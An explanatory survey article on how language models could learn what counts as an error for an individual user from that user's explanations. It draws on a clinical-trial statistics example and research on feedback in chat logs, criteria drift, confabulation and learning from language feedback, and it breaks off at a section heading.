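# Learning what counts as an error for an individual user from that user's explanations

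## What makes a response wrong for one particular user

Individual error semantics means what counts as an error for one user of a language model, and why. A language model is the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers mostly judge its answers by standards that nearly every reader shares, such as correct facts and working code. But an answer can meet those standards and still be wrong for the person who asked, because it misses their goal, contradicts the assumptions of their field or breaks a constraint they work under. Users sometimes explain this to the model in plain sentences. The practical question is what a system can learn from such an explanation and how it can store the lesson so that the user doesn't have to repeat it.

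Research on this is new and scattered, with no agreed way to represent one person's standards. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as fixing a model's mistakes on benchmark questions or fitting its explanations to a reader's level. Much of it also relies on simulated users, which are language models playing a person with fixed, hidden preferences. Such results are weaker evidence about real people, who may not know what they want until they see it.

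### The statistician's complaint

Suppose a statistician on a drug trial asks a model to summarise the results. The model writes "no effect (p = 0.08)", using only the patients who completed their treatment to compute the p-value. The statistician replies that the summary is wrong. The team wants the probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a set threshold, uses Bayesian priors, and must analyse all randomised patients, including those who stopped taking the drug.

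The wish for a probability is a goal, because it concerns what the summary is for. A p-value doesn't meet that goal, because it is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, supposing that the drug does nothing and that the test's other assumptions hold. It also depends on the size of the trial, so a trivial effect can produce a small p-value in a large trial, while an effect that matters to patients can miss the cut-off in a small one. In the FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the most common success criterion for a Bayesian trial has the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the true size of the effect, a is the smallest effect worth having, and c is the probability that would support a conclusion that the drug works. Ji (2026) argues in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug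 and Biologic Clinical Trials* that decision-makers typically want a probability of this sort.

To calculate that probability from the data, the team needs a prior, a distribution representing what it knew about the effect before the trial. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the new data into a posterior distribution, which gives the probability. Working this way is a domain assumption, something the user's field or team takes as given. The choice of prior can change the result considerably. Suppose the 0.08 came from an ordinary two-sided test and the estimate favoured benefit, which puts it about 1.75 standard errors above zero. Under a normal model with a flat prior, which adds no outside information, the probability of some benefit is about 96%, and the probability that the benefit exceeds half the observed estimate is about 81%. With a sceptical prior, centred on zero and as precise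 as the trial itself, those figures fall to 89% and 50%. The model's answer of "no effect" left out these probabilities and their dependence on the prior.

Frequentist methods, which assign no probabilities to the effect itself and rely on quantities such as the p-value, are still more common in clinical trials than Bayesian ones, according to the FDA's short summary of its guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). So the model's choice of method was ordinary, and many statisticians would have accepted it, but it was wrong for this team.

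The team must analyse everyone randomised, whatever else it would like from the summary. This constraint is much less personal than the taste for priors. The international drug-regulation body ICH describes the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers follow, assess and analyse participants whether or not they kept to the planned treatment. Dropping people breaks the comparison that randomisation set up. People who stick to a treatment may be healthier to begin with, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, warns of bias when the rate of dropping out, or the reasons for it, differ between the groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, its counterpart for published trial reports, adds that the excluded participants are unlikely to resemble the rest. Still, the rule has legitimate exceptions. Some trials define a second, "per protocol"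 population of people who completed the study without major deviations, and a statistician running that analysis would want to exclude most of the patients this team forbids the model to drop.

The words "no effect" would be a mistake for any reader. A p-value above 0.05, the customary cut-off, means only that the data are not very unusual if the drug does nothing, and they may be just as unsurprising if it does something. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of five studies that each have p = 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard method of combining them gives p = 0.01. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* calls inferring "no difference" from p > 0.05 arguably the most common misinterpretation.

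So one short reply can mix errors that are wrong for everyone with errors that are wrong for this user, and the constraint falls somewhere between the two. A system that learns from the complaint needs to separate them. If it treats the whole complaint as specific to this statistician, it will repeat the claim that p = 0.08 means no effect in its replies to other people. Treating everything as general would lead it to use Bayesian priors for users who don't need them. An incomplete fix is also easy to miss. Changing "no effect" to "not statistically significant" corrects the general mistake, but the team still can't use the summary.

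### A notation for standards and errors

A little notation helps to keep these things apart. It is home-made, and no published work uses it. Let S_u be the set of standards that user u holds, where a standard is any goal, domain assumption or constraint against which the user judges a response. For a request x and a response y, the errors are

E_u(x, y) = { s in S_u : s applies to x, and y violates s }.

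The response is wrong for u if this set has any members. In the example it has four: the goal, the assumption about priors, the constraint on patients, and the rule against inferring "no effect" from a large p-value. The last rule is also in nearly every other competent reader's set, and calling an error general means only that.

Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether s applies to x. Suppose the statistician next asks for a summary of a rival company's published paper, which reports only p-values. The demand for a posterior probability may still hold, in which case the model should say that the paper doesn't allow one. Or the statistician may only want to know what the rivals reported. The original reply is consistent with both. The scope of a standard is the set of future requests to which it applies, with its conditions and exceptions. An explanation is evidence about scope as well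 as about what belongs in S_u, but it usually provides less evidence about scope because the user was talking about one response to one request.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea in a benchmark for personalized answers. It describes a user's preferences for a given problem as a list of attributes, such as the amount of jargon or empathy, each with a preferred value and a weight for its importance. The benchmark grades a response on each attribute, and the response's alignment score is the weighted sum of those grades. The list depends on both the user and the problem. In the paper's example, Alice wants precise medical terminology while studying for an exam but plain language when she has an emergency herself. A system that stored "Alice likes technical terms" after the exam would use the wrong language in the emergency.

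Even people find it hard to judge which attributes matter in which situations. When three annotators labelled attributes as relevant or irrelevant across 20 scenarios, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.463, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This suggests that an outsider will often guess wrong. The annotators were judging on behalf of invented personas, so the figure doesn't measure how sure people are about where their own standards apply.

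Li and colleagues tested 21 leading models of the time on ten tasks and found that 29.0% of attempts to personalize an answer fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. The models had up to five turns to find out what the user wanted, but asked 1.42 questions on average. The users were simulated and gave short, factual replies, so the results mainly show how models cope with users who say little, not how they handle unprompted complaints.

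*PrefDisco* also differs from the notation above in treating correctness as the same for everybody. Whatever varies between users is a preference, which a response can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. On that division, "no effect" is incorrect and the rest of the statistician's complaint concerns preferences. This is an awkward description of the missing patients, because the team can't submit a summary that leaves them out.

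### What each kind of feedback reveals

Users can signal a problem with a response in several ways, and most systems use the ones that are easier to collect. The table shows what a developer could learn if the statistician had used each of them.

| Feedback | What the statistician does | What it reveals | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives two stars out of five | Something is wrong | Which words, and by what standard |
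| Pairwise preference | Picks "not statistically significant (p = 0.08)" over "no effect (p = 0.08)" | One version is better than the other | Whether the better one is acceptable |
| Edit | Replaces the sentence with a posterior probability | Which words had to go, and what belongs there | Why, and whether to do the same next time |
| Correction | Writes "give the probability for all randomised patients" | What the response should have done | Whether this is a goal, a habit or a binding rule |
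| Explanation | Writes "we decide by the chance of exceeding a threshold, so a p-value is no use to us" | The standard behind the error | Often the exact fix, and much of the scope |

A rating leaves the most possibilities open. With four candidate standards, there are fifteen ways to break at least one, and a bare "wrong" is compatible with all of them. The pairwise choice is more misleading. Both options use a p-value, no prior and only the completers, so a developer who trains on the choice rewards a summary that breaks three of the team's standards. An edit may not show the reason for its most important change. If the statistician recomputes the figure on all the patients, only a number or two changes in the text, and nothing there links the new number to the requirement to include every patient.

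A single message can be both an explanation and a correction. "We must analyse everyone randomised" explains the error by naming the rule, and corrects it by implying what to do. The distinction is still useful because a message can contain one without the other. If the user had written "Use all the patients", the model would have done the same recalculation, but it would have been unclear whether the user was stating a rule of the field or a preference for this one table.

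Few studies directly compare these signals for one person's standards. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) reports a user study that offers an analogy from programming. Participants helped a system work out which program they wanted, either by answering multiple-choice questions or by writing the output the program should give for a certain input. Wrong outputs that participants wrote themselves, such as a faulty data record, showed what they had misunderstood, whereas a wrong choice left the researchers with no record of the reasoning behind it. But participants rarely chose wrong options, so easy questions also have an advantage. The analogy is limited because the errors were the participants' own and the task had a right answer.

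*FLEx* (2026) addresses more directly how explanations compare with corrections. Its method condenses a few explanations of a model's past errors into a short text and adds that text to later prompts. The paper attributes part of the improvement to using explanations that had passed a check, rather than unchecked explanations or corrected solutions. The errors were benchmark mistakes, which are wrong for every user, so the result supports the general value of sound explanations but doesn't show whether explaining what is wrong for one particular user would also help.

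### Preferences, context and weights

Developers rely on the thinner signals partly because their training methods can already use them. According to Li and colleagues, developers usually train a model to solve tasks correctly and then align it with aggregated human preferences. In a common version of the second step, people compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r. They choose the scores so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Then they adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. Other versions train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

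The statistician's problem comes from aggregating people's choices. If nine in ten people comparing trial summaries prefer the frequentist one, the fitted scores put it ahead by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine, and training pushes the model towards frequentist summaries for everybody. The tenth person's choice enters the data as a minority vote, and the scores don't record that this person had a reason for it or that the reason would still hold tomorrow.

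This sort of training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The change lasts and can affect any later request, including requests from other people who share the same copy of the model. The context is the text the model receives with the current request: the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any notes that software has fetched from storage. An explanation in the context can influence the next answer without any training, but its effect ends with the conversation unless a program saves it and adds it to the context of later requests where it applies. Deciding which requests those are is again the question of scope.

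### The User-Centric Error Modeling proposal

Momen Ghazouani's concept paper *User-Centric Error Modeling Toward Cognitive Personalization in Language Model Systems*, published in The Ilantic Journal in early 2026, proposes that models should learn each user's definition of error from that user's explanations. An unsigned review on the journal's blog, *Reframing AI Personalization Through User-Defined Error Semantics*, describes the paper's argument. The review is not independent, because the journal published the paper, but it raises serious objections.

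According to the reviewer, Ghazouani objects that current personalization adjusts surface features of the output, namely tone, length and formatting. A model might learn that someone likes concise answers but never learn that this person works in a Bayesian framework and rejects frequentist reasoning. Ghazouani therefore wants users to explain why an output is incorrect relative to their goals, domain assumptions and patterns of reasoning, and calls the result user-defined error semantics. These three categories only partly match the division into goals, assumptions and constraints. A pattern of reasoning, such as always arguing from a prior, can usually be treated as a domain assumption. A duty imposed from outside, like the statistician's, fits less easily into any of Ghazouani's categories, although the reviewer mentions professional constraints elsewhere.

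The learning takes place in a closed loop. The model produces an output, and the user explains what is wrong with it. The system uses the explanation to update a persistent representation of what that user counts as an error. This representation guides later outputs, which the user can also correct. Ghazouani expects many errors and corrections at first, then a maintenance phase in which errors become rare. The statistician would write a paragraph explaining what was wrong with the first summary and, with luck, would not need to correct the tenth. The reviewer doubts that most people would do the work needed to reach that phase, and users seldom explain errors even once.

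Ghazouani does not specify what form the representation updated by the loop should take. It might be an explicit set of constraints, a region in an embedding space (a numerical map in which similar texts lie close together), or a fine-tuned component of the model. These would behave very differently. For example, the statistician could read a written constraint, notice that it wrongly covers the rival company's paper, and narrow it, but could not do this with a fine-tuned component. The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the loop would reach a stable result with any of them. Its open problems include how far to generalize a correction, what to do when a user's explanations contradict each other, and how to evaluate a system when the only ground truth is one person's judgement. Ghazouani also leaves open who should make the final decision about what is correct.

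The proposal rests on a distinction between preference and error, and the reviewer's most searching objection is that the two overlap. Some preference feedback already conveys where a user's errors begin, and some explanations of errors express a liking for a style of reasoning. The objection has force because any graded preference defines an error once the user sets a minimum grade, and different users will set it in different places. One Bayesian statistician would reject a summary without a prior, while another would dislike the omission but still use the summary. Both could write "we work with Bayesian priors," so that sentence would not show whether its writer counts a missing prior as an error.

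A learner doesn't need a sharp boundary here if it keeps the user's reason and some estimate of how strictly the user holds to it. It could then redo the analysis because of the missing patients and ask about the missing prior. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that error explanations are a new kind of signal that preference-based methods can't use. The reviewer expects any working version to use familiar techniques, including fine-tuning on comparisons between responses.

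## How users explain errors and what they leave out

Ghazouani's loop depends on users saying why a response is wrong. In records of real conversations, many users signal that something is wrong. But researchers sort these complaints by what the user did about the problem, and the data seldom include the user's reason.

### Complaints in chat logs

*Naturally Occurring Feedback Is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024) divides users' negative reactions into four types. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same scheme. For example, a nurse might ask a chatbot for houses to rent near a hospital and dislike the list it returns.

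- *Rephrasing.* The nurse puts the request in other words: "By house, I mean apartments, not condo."
- *Pointing out an error without a correction.* "That's wrong."
- *Pointing out an error with a correction.* "Take out the third one."
- *Asking for clarification.* "Which of these have parking?" The answer left out something the nurse wanted to know.

(The first example comes from the labelling instructions that Liu and colleagues wrote, and the others are invented.)

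None of these labels records the user's reason. Suppose the nurse writes, "Take out the third one, I'm on call and have to reach the ward in fifteen minutes." This gets the same label as "Take out the third one." The fifteen-minute limit would help with every later search, but a developer who trains on the labels never sees it. When a message fits several negative types, the annotators choose the most informative one. Corrections rank highest, and there is no higher category for a correction that comes with a reason.

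To find out how common these reactions are, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly comparing chatbots on a public website, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They discarded one faulty conversation from the first set. The table gives the share of messages that contained positive or negative feedback.

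| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative. Refusals don't explain why, because models refused in fewer than 3% of the responses the researchers sampled. Praise was rare, and users gave some of it to models for complying with harmful requests.

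These percentages are not base rates, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already selected for containing feedback. The counts also conflict with other figures in the same paper. According to its text, "more than half" of later messages contain feedback, but its averaged scores for automatic detection are only possible if about three quarters of the labelled messages contained none. The safest reading is that feedback is common once a conversation continues past the first answer, but its exact share is unknown.

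Even people find feedback hard to label. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which type it was. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse. With the researchers' best prompt, it chose the right label for 49% of messages when it had to distinguish all the types. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Newer models would probably do better, but an automatic count of complaints may still miss many of them.

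*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that seems to contradict this. In WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from ChatGPT logs, only 38,992 of about a million conversations (3.89%) contain feedback. Much of the gap arises because WildFeedback counts whole conversations, including those that ended after one answer and so had no room for feedback. If nine of ten conversations end after the first answer and the tenth continues for five more messages, all complaints, then only one conversation in ten contains feedback, but every follow-up message does. The methods also differ. WildFeedback used a program to find feedback in the logs, whereas Liu and colleagues read a small, partly preselected sample by hand and counted even rephrasings and requests for more detail as feedback.

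Neither figure measures how many complaints include a reason. Complaints with reasons must be rarer than complaints overall, and the examples that Sharma and colleagues quote from WildFeedback, such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural", suggest that they are much rarer. The second complaint at least names a quality, but a model would have to guess what this user means by "natural".

### Why people don't explain

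Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users at technology companies and universities. The other five, including schoolteachers and retirees, had little experience using chatbots for complicated tasks.

When an answer went wrong, participants often began by sending the request again, which one attributed to "sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, tried a different model or fixed the text themselves. The inexperienced users mostly gave up. One hadn't known they could give feedback, and another said ChatGPT had never asked for any.

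Some people wanted to explain errors but couldn't. One participant said that explaining why a response is wrong "is hard", and the researchers list three others who had the same trouble. Another knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it so that the model interpreted it correctly, and a third found it difficult to describe where things should go in a chart. One person held back because they were still learning about the subject from the model's answers. A user in that position may not yet have a standard for what counts as an error.

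The researchers arranged these difficulties into four barriers. They borrowed the framework from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. Each barrier has a side that belongs to the model and a side that belongs to the user:

- *Common ground.* The model loses track of the goal, and the user quits or restarts, which throws away everything the two had established.
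- *Verifiability.* The model invents facts or sources, and the user lacks the time to check them.
- *Communication.* The model apologises where it should ask a question, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- *Informativeness.* The model does too much or too little, and the user answers with something like "try again".

The researchers list four barriers largely because they started from Grice's four maxims and derived one barrier from each. The first author also coded the interviews alone. The claim that the failures reinforce each other is more persuasive. Users have to make the effort to explain before they know whether it will help, so someone who has watched a model apologise and then repeat its mistake has good reason to stop explaining.

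If effort is the obstacle, a better interface might reduce it. Sharma and colleagues tested this by building FeedbackGPT, a web page that resembles ChatGPT, runs on GPT-4o and adds seven aids. Users can comment on highlighted passages, undo and redo turns, and send stock instructions with one click. In a side panel called the Feedback Huddle, the model asks the user short questions until a vague reaction becomes a concrete request. Another aid suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it. A sixth generates an account of how the model interpreted the feedback, and the last shows alternative responses side by side.

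Twenty people each completed two writing tasks that drew on their own experience, such as a fellowship application. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers then coded every message in which a participant evaluated or tried to steer the draft.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that refer to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% | below 0.05 |
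| Messages that say what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% | below 0.01 |
| Messages with clear wording | 77.6% | 84.9% | 0.46 |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 | below 0.01 |

The aids helped people say which passage to change and what to do with it. This is probably due largely to being able to point at a sentence, which several participants praised in the comments feature. The evidence that the aids helped people word their feedback more clearly is weaker. Participants felt that they expressed themselves better, but the rise in clear messages could easily be chance, and some still sent requests like "Need one more version". The growth in message length may also overstate the system's effect, because FeedbackGPT adds each highlighted passage to the user's message, and the quoted text would count toward the number of characters.

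More feedback did not make participants happier with the result, which they rated 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT. Productivity was just as close, and nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still lay with them. The study did not measure whether messages gave reasons. A comment such as "shorten this paragraph" on a highlighted passage would have scored well because it is specific and actionable, but it gives no standard that applies to the next document. The experiment therefore shows that an interface can help users give better corrections, but not whether it can get them to explain those corrections.

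### Criteria drift

Even a willing and articulate user may be unable to state a standard in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who build products on language models. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests of a model's output. Most worked on a program that extracted well-known people and things from 100 tweets. They wrote or chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and checked how well EvalGen's tests matched their marks.

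The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by doing the marking. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change "criteria drift." Sometimes participants added a criterion because they saw a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they kept a criterion's wording but changed its meaning. For example, two participants began with the rule that the program should extract only proper nouns, and failed any output that contained something else. After seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

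People's standards drift, so their old judgements are an unreliable record of what they now want. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, not because it seemed bad. A system that learned from those marks would have learned a standard the participant had already dropped.

Two people in the study also used the same words for different standards. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the program shouldn't extract Nike at all. Another wanted Nike in the list, but without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same test, which looked for the character "#" and suited only the second person. If either had complained "no hashtags" to a chatbot, the complaint wouldn't have shown which standard they held.

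The user's standards, S_u, therefore can't be a fixed list that the system gradually uncovers, because reading responses changes the list. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria settle once a person has seen enough responses, though the sessions, which lasted 45 to 75 minutes, were too short to find out. They argue that people adapt their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so new outputs will keep producing new criteria. They compare this to how judges must decide the present case while expecting later cases to make them reconsider.

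However, if outputs shape criteria this strongly, some of the drift may have little to do with what the person cares about. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues illustrate this concern in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026). They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services as clients or students. For each of three tasks in their field, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease, participants wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three responses from different models.

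People wrote about as many criteria in the second phase, after seeing responses, as in the first, and some of the new ones corrected mistakes. One dietitian added that the answer should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling, because a response had recommended them. The dietitian presumably disapproved of these diets all along and hadn't thought to forbid them. Other new criteria reflected how the responses were written. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the output was understandable before seeing responses, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One wanted a bulleted list of foods after reading responses formatted that way. The criteria of experts and lay users also became more alike, since everybody was reacting to the same features.

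Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a response to the particular outputs shown. They liken the second possibility to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. Their study can't separate the two, because all the participants in a field read the same three responses to each task. If people given different responses still arrived at the same new criteria, that would suggest the responses had reminded them of standards they already held.

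A system that stores standards should give the two explanations different scopes. The objection to carb cycling should still apply next month, to a different client who wants to lose weight. The wish for bullet points may apply only to the document that prompted it. In both cases, the user added the explanation after reading a response, so the system can't tell them apart by timing.

### Helping users find their criteria

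Two systems from 2026 are built on the assumption that criteria will change, and are meant to make the changes easier. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), users write a rubric and a language model scores a piece of writing on each criterion. Users can ask why the text got a given score, why it didn't get another, and how to revise it to get a higher one. They get the same help with the rubric itself, which the model scores against a "rubric of rubrics" that covers whether the criteria fit the task, whether the levels are distinct and whether the language is descriptive. A user who disagrees with a score can change the rubric and try again.

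In an experiment with 36 people who each designed two rubrics, those using iRULER produced better rubrics than people who had only general comments from a model or a read-only score table. They also found the feedback more helpful and closer to their own judgement. However, a language model scored the rubrics using the same criteria that had guided the iRULER group's revisions. Two human experts checked the automatic scoring, but only for essays from a separate experiment on revising. The result is good evidence that people can write clearer rubrics with help, but it doesn't show that those rubrics describe more accurately what their writers want, especially when the model has suggested much of the wording. Another six people tried the whole cycle of writing, applying and refining a rubric, too few to show how often refinement helps.

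Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, present Attune, a system that reduces the need for users to put their criteria into words. Before building it, they watched 12 practitioners adjust a model's scores for items such as job applications and patient records by chatting with it. The practitioners discovered criteria as they worked, and one got stuck, saying "I don't know how to phrase this". In Attune, a model compares records in pairs, assigns scores and then derives criteria and rules that would account for them. The user can edit the rules, or can drag a record to a different score and let the system work out what should change. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives the highest urgency to an injured child who has a pulse and makes eye contact, while a clinician would put the case two levels lower. With Attune, the clinician could move that patient without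 first explaining the rule behind the change.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune and quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. This is encouraging for ease of use, but people may agree with a system's proposed reason for their judgement only because it sounds plausible.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Psychologists have long suspected that people also accept plausible reasons they make up themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had played a part when the experimenters suggested it.

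In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised word pairs and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, this raised the share of target answers from about 10% to 20%. The students almost never cited the pairs when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons such as their mother using Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused a judgement, so they infer a reason from their general ideas about what would cause it. An outsider would often guess the same reason.

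In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when the count included people who later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some pointed to features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. These explanations showed no clear difference from those for real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were. The researchers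 named the effect choice blindness.

Judging faces seen for a few seconds is very different from applying professional standards. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg studied something closer to those standards in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a form that secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants then discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. People noticed reversals more often when they had given a strong rating, but they missed about a third even at the ends of the scale.

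None of these experiments involved a language model's responses, and their designs may make introspection look less reliable than it is for users explaining their complaints. The experimenters picked influences that nobody would think to mention, or deceived participants about which option they had chosen. Someone complaining about a response can usually reread it and check whether the fault is there. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat an explanation as a reliable report of what caused the complaint. A reader who says a summary is too long might have been put off by its tone, and then shortening it won't help.

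But besides reporting what caused a judgement, an explanation can state a rule that the user wants the system to follow. That rule can apply to future work even if it didn't produce the first judgement. Suppose the statistician with the trial summary disliked the phrase "no effect" on sight and only afterwards thought of the missing patients. The trial's protocol still requires analysing everyone randomised, whatever prompted the objection. Likewise, a manager who rejects a report in a bad mood and then says "every figure needs a source" has given an instruction that the next report can be checked against.

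This reply works best for constraints, which an outsider can often confirm from a document, and fairly well for a field's assumptions. It is weaker for goals and weakest for matters of taste, where the only way to test a stated standard is to see whether the user likes responses that meet it. For taste, the learner needs an accurate account of what pleases the user, and the experiments suggest that the user may not have one.

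Explaining an error may also change the user's standard. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of people's answers to a political survey. Participants failed to correct about half of the altered answers, and their attitudes shifted towards those answers when they retook the survey later in the session and again a week afterwards. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the views they were told they held. A user who makes up a reason for disliking a response may therefore come to believe in that reason. The standard stored from the explanation would then predict the user's later judgements better, even if it misdescribed why they disliked the first response.

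## How much an explanation adds to knowing that the answer was wrong

An explanation takes more effort to write than the word "wrong", so a system that asks for one should learn more from it. In theory it can learn far more, if the explanation is sound and the system can interpret it. The results of experiments on language models are less clear, and in one experiment the models did better without written explanations.

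### A model of learning from comments

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, describe the problem as a repeated game. In each round t the learner takes an action A_t, such as writing a response, and receives a comment in words. The action also earns a reward R_t between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees this number. Its regret after T rounds is the total reward it missed by not always taking the best action:

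Regret(T) = Σ_t (R_max − E[R_t])

A learner succeeds if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The learner chooses actions by comparing hypotheses, which are pieces of text. In the statistician's case, one might be "this user wants posterior probabilities, calculated from all randomised patients". Each hypothesis η implies a reward r_η(a) for every action a and the comments that action would receive. One hypothesis, η*, is true.

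A hypothesis verifier is a function ℓ(a, o, η) that checks hypothesis η against comment o on action a. It equals 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the comment, and otherwise gives a loss of up to 1. A hypothesis with zero loss isn't necessarily true, because the comments may not have contradicted it yet. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads and is told "match". That can't happen if the probability is 0, so this hypothesis gets a loss of 1 and the other two get 0. A bare "miss" would have ruled out none of the three, but if the comment had been "miss, and the coin seems tail-heavy", a good verifier could have penalised the 0.5 hypothesis.

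The theory rests on three assumptions:

- *Known rewards.* The learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies for each action, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
- *A working verifier.* The learner can tell whether a comment contradicts a hypothesis.
- *Unbiased comments.* Individual comments may mislead, but on average no false hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

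### How much each kind of comment narrows the search

Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of actions the learner could take in a row, with comments on each, and still be unsure how good the next action is. A lower number means each comment reveals more about the hidden rewards.

The formal definition uses a tolerance ε. An action a depends on earlier actions a_1, …, a_n if the following holds for every pair of hypotheses η and η′:

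if Σ_i ( E[ℓ(a_i, O, η)] − ℓ_min(a_i) ) ≤ ε², then |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here O is a comment of the kind η′ would produce, and ℓ_min is the lowest expected loss any hypothesis could achieve on such comments. The action a is dependent on the earlier actions if every two hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the earlier comments give nearly the same reward for a. Otherwise, a is independent of them. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some tolerance no smaller than ε.

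The paper's main example is a hidden solution with L steps, each chosen from S possibilities. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for five steps with ten possibilities each, as orders of magnitude that leave out constants.

| Comment | Order | S = 10, L = 5 | How the learner can proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 100,000 | Try whole solutions until one works |
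| Position of the first error | S × L | 50 | Try steps at one position, then move to the next |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 | Fix at least one step per round |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | Copy it |

Direct counting gives similar figures. A learner that is told the position of its first error can choose at most nine wrong steps at each of the five positions, so it fails at most 45 times. If it is told only that the answer was wrong, it could fail 99,999 times.

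The paper labels the second row "explanation", but that row gives only the position of the error, not the reason the step is wrong. None of the comments in the table states a standard that would apply to another problem. The full solution is the most efficient comment only because the learner faces the same problem again, and users rarely ask for the same thing twice. A model could copy a perfect summary of one drug trial, but the comment "we must analyse everyone randomised" would also help it with the next trial. The theory extends to requests that change from round to round, but the example doesn't use this.

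Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, come closer to the case of a user with standing requirements. They assume the user has K hidden constraints from a list of H candidates. If comments can only contradict the learner's guesses, the number of guesses it has to test grows with H. If comments name the violated constraints, the number grows with K/p instead, where p is the chance of extracting a missing constraint from an informative comment. For a user with four constraints out of 200 candidates, a learner that extracts a missing constraint from half of the informative comments needs about 8 tests rather than 200, again ignoring constants. Explanations therefore help more when there are more candidate constraints.

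Explanations can also omit information that a rating provides. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments can distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. A comment such as "You left out the prior" may not meet this condition, because it doesn't show how strictly the user holds that standard. A rating would give some indication, so a system could ask for both a comment and a rating.

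### HELiX

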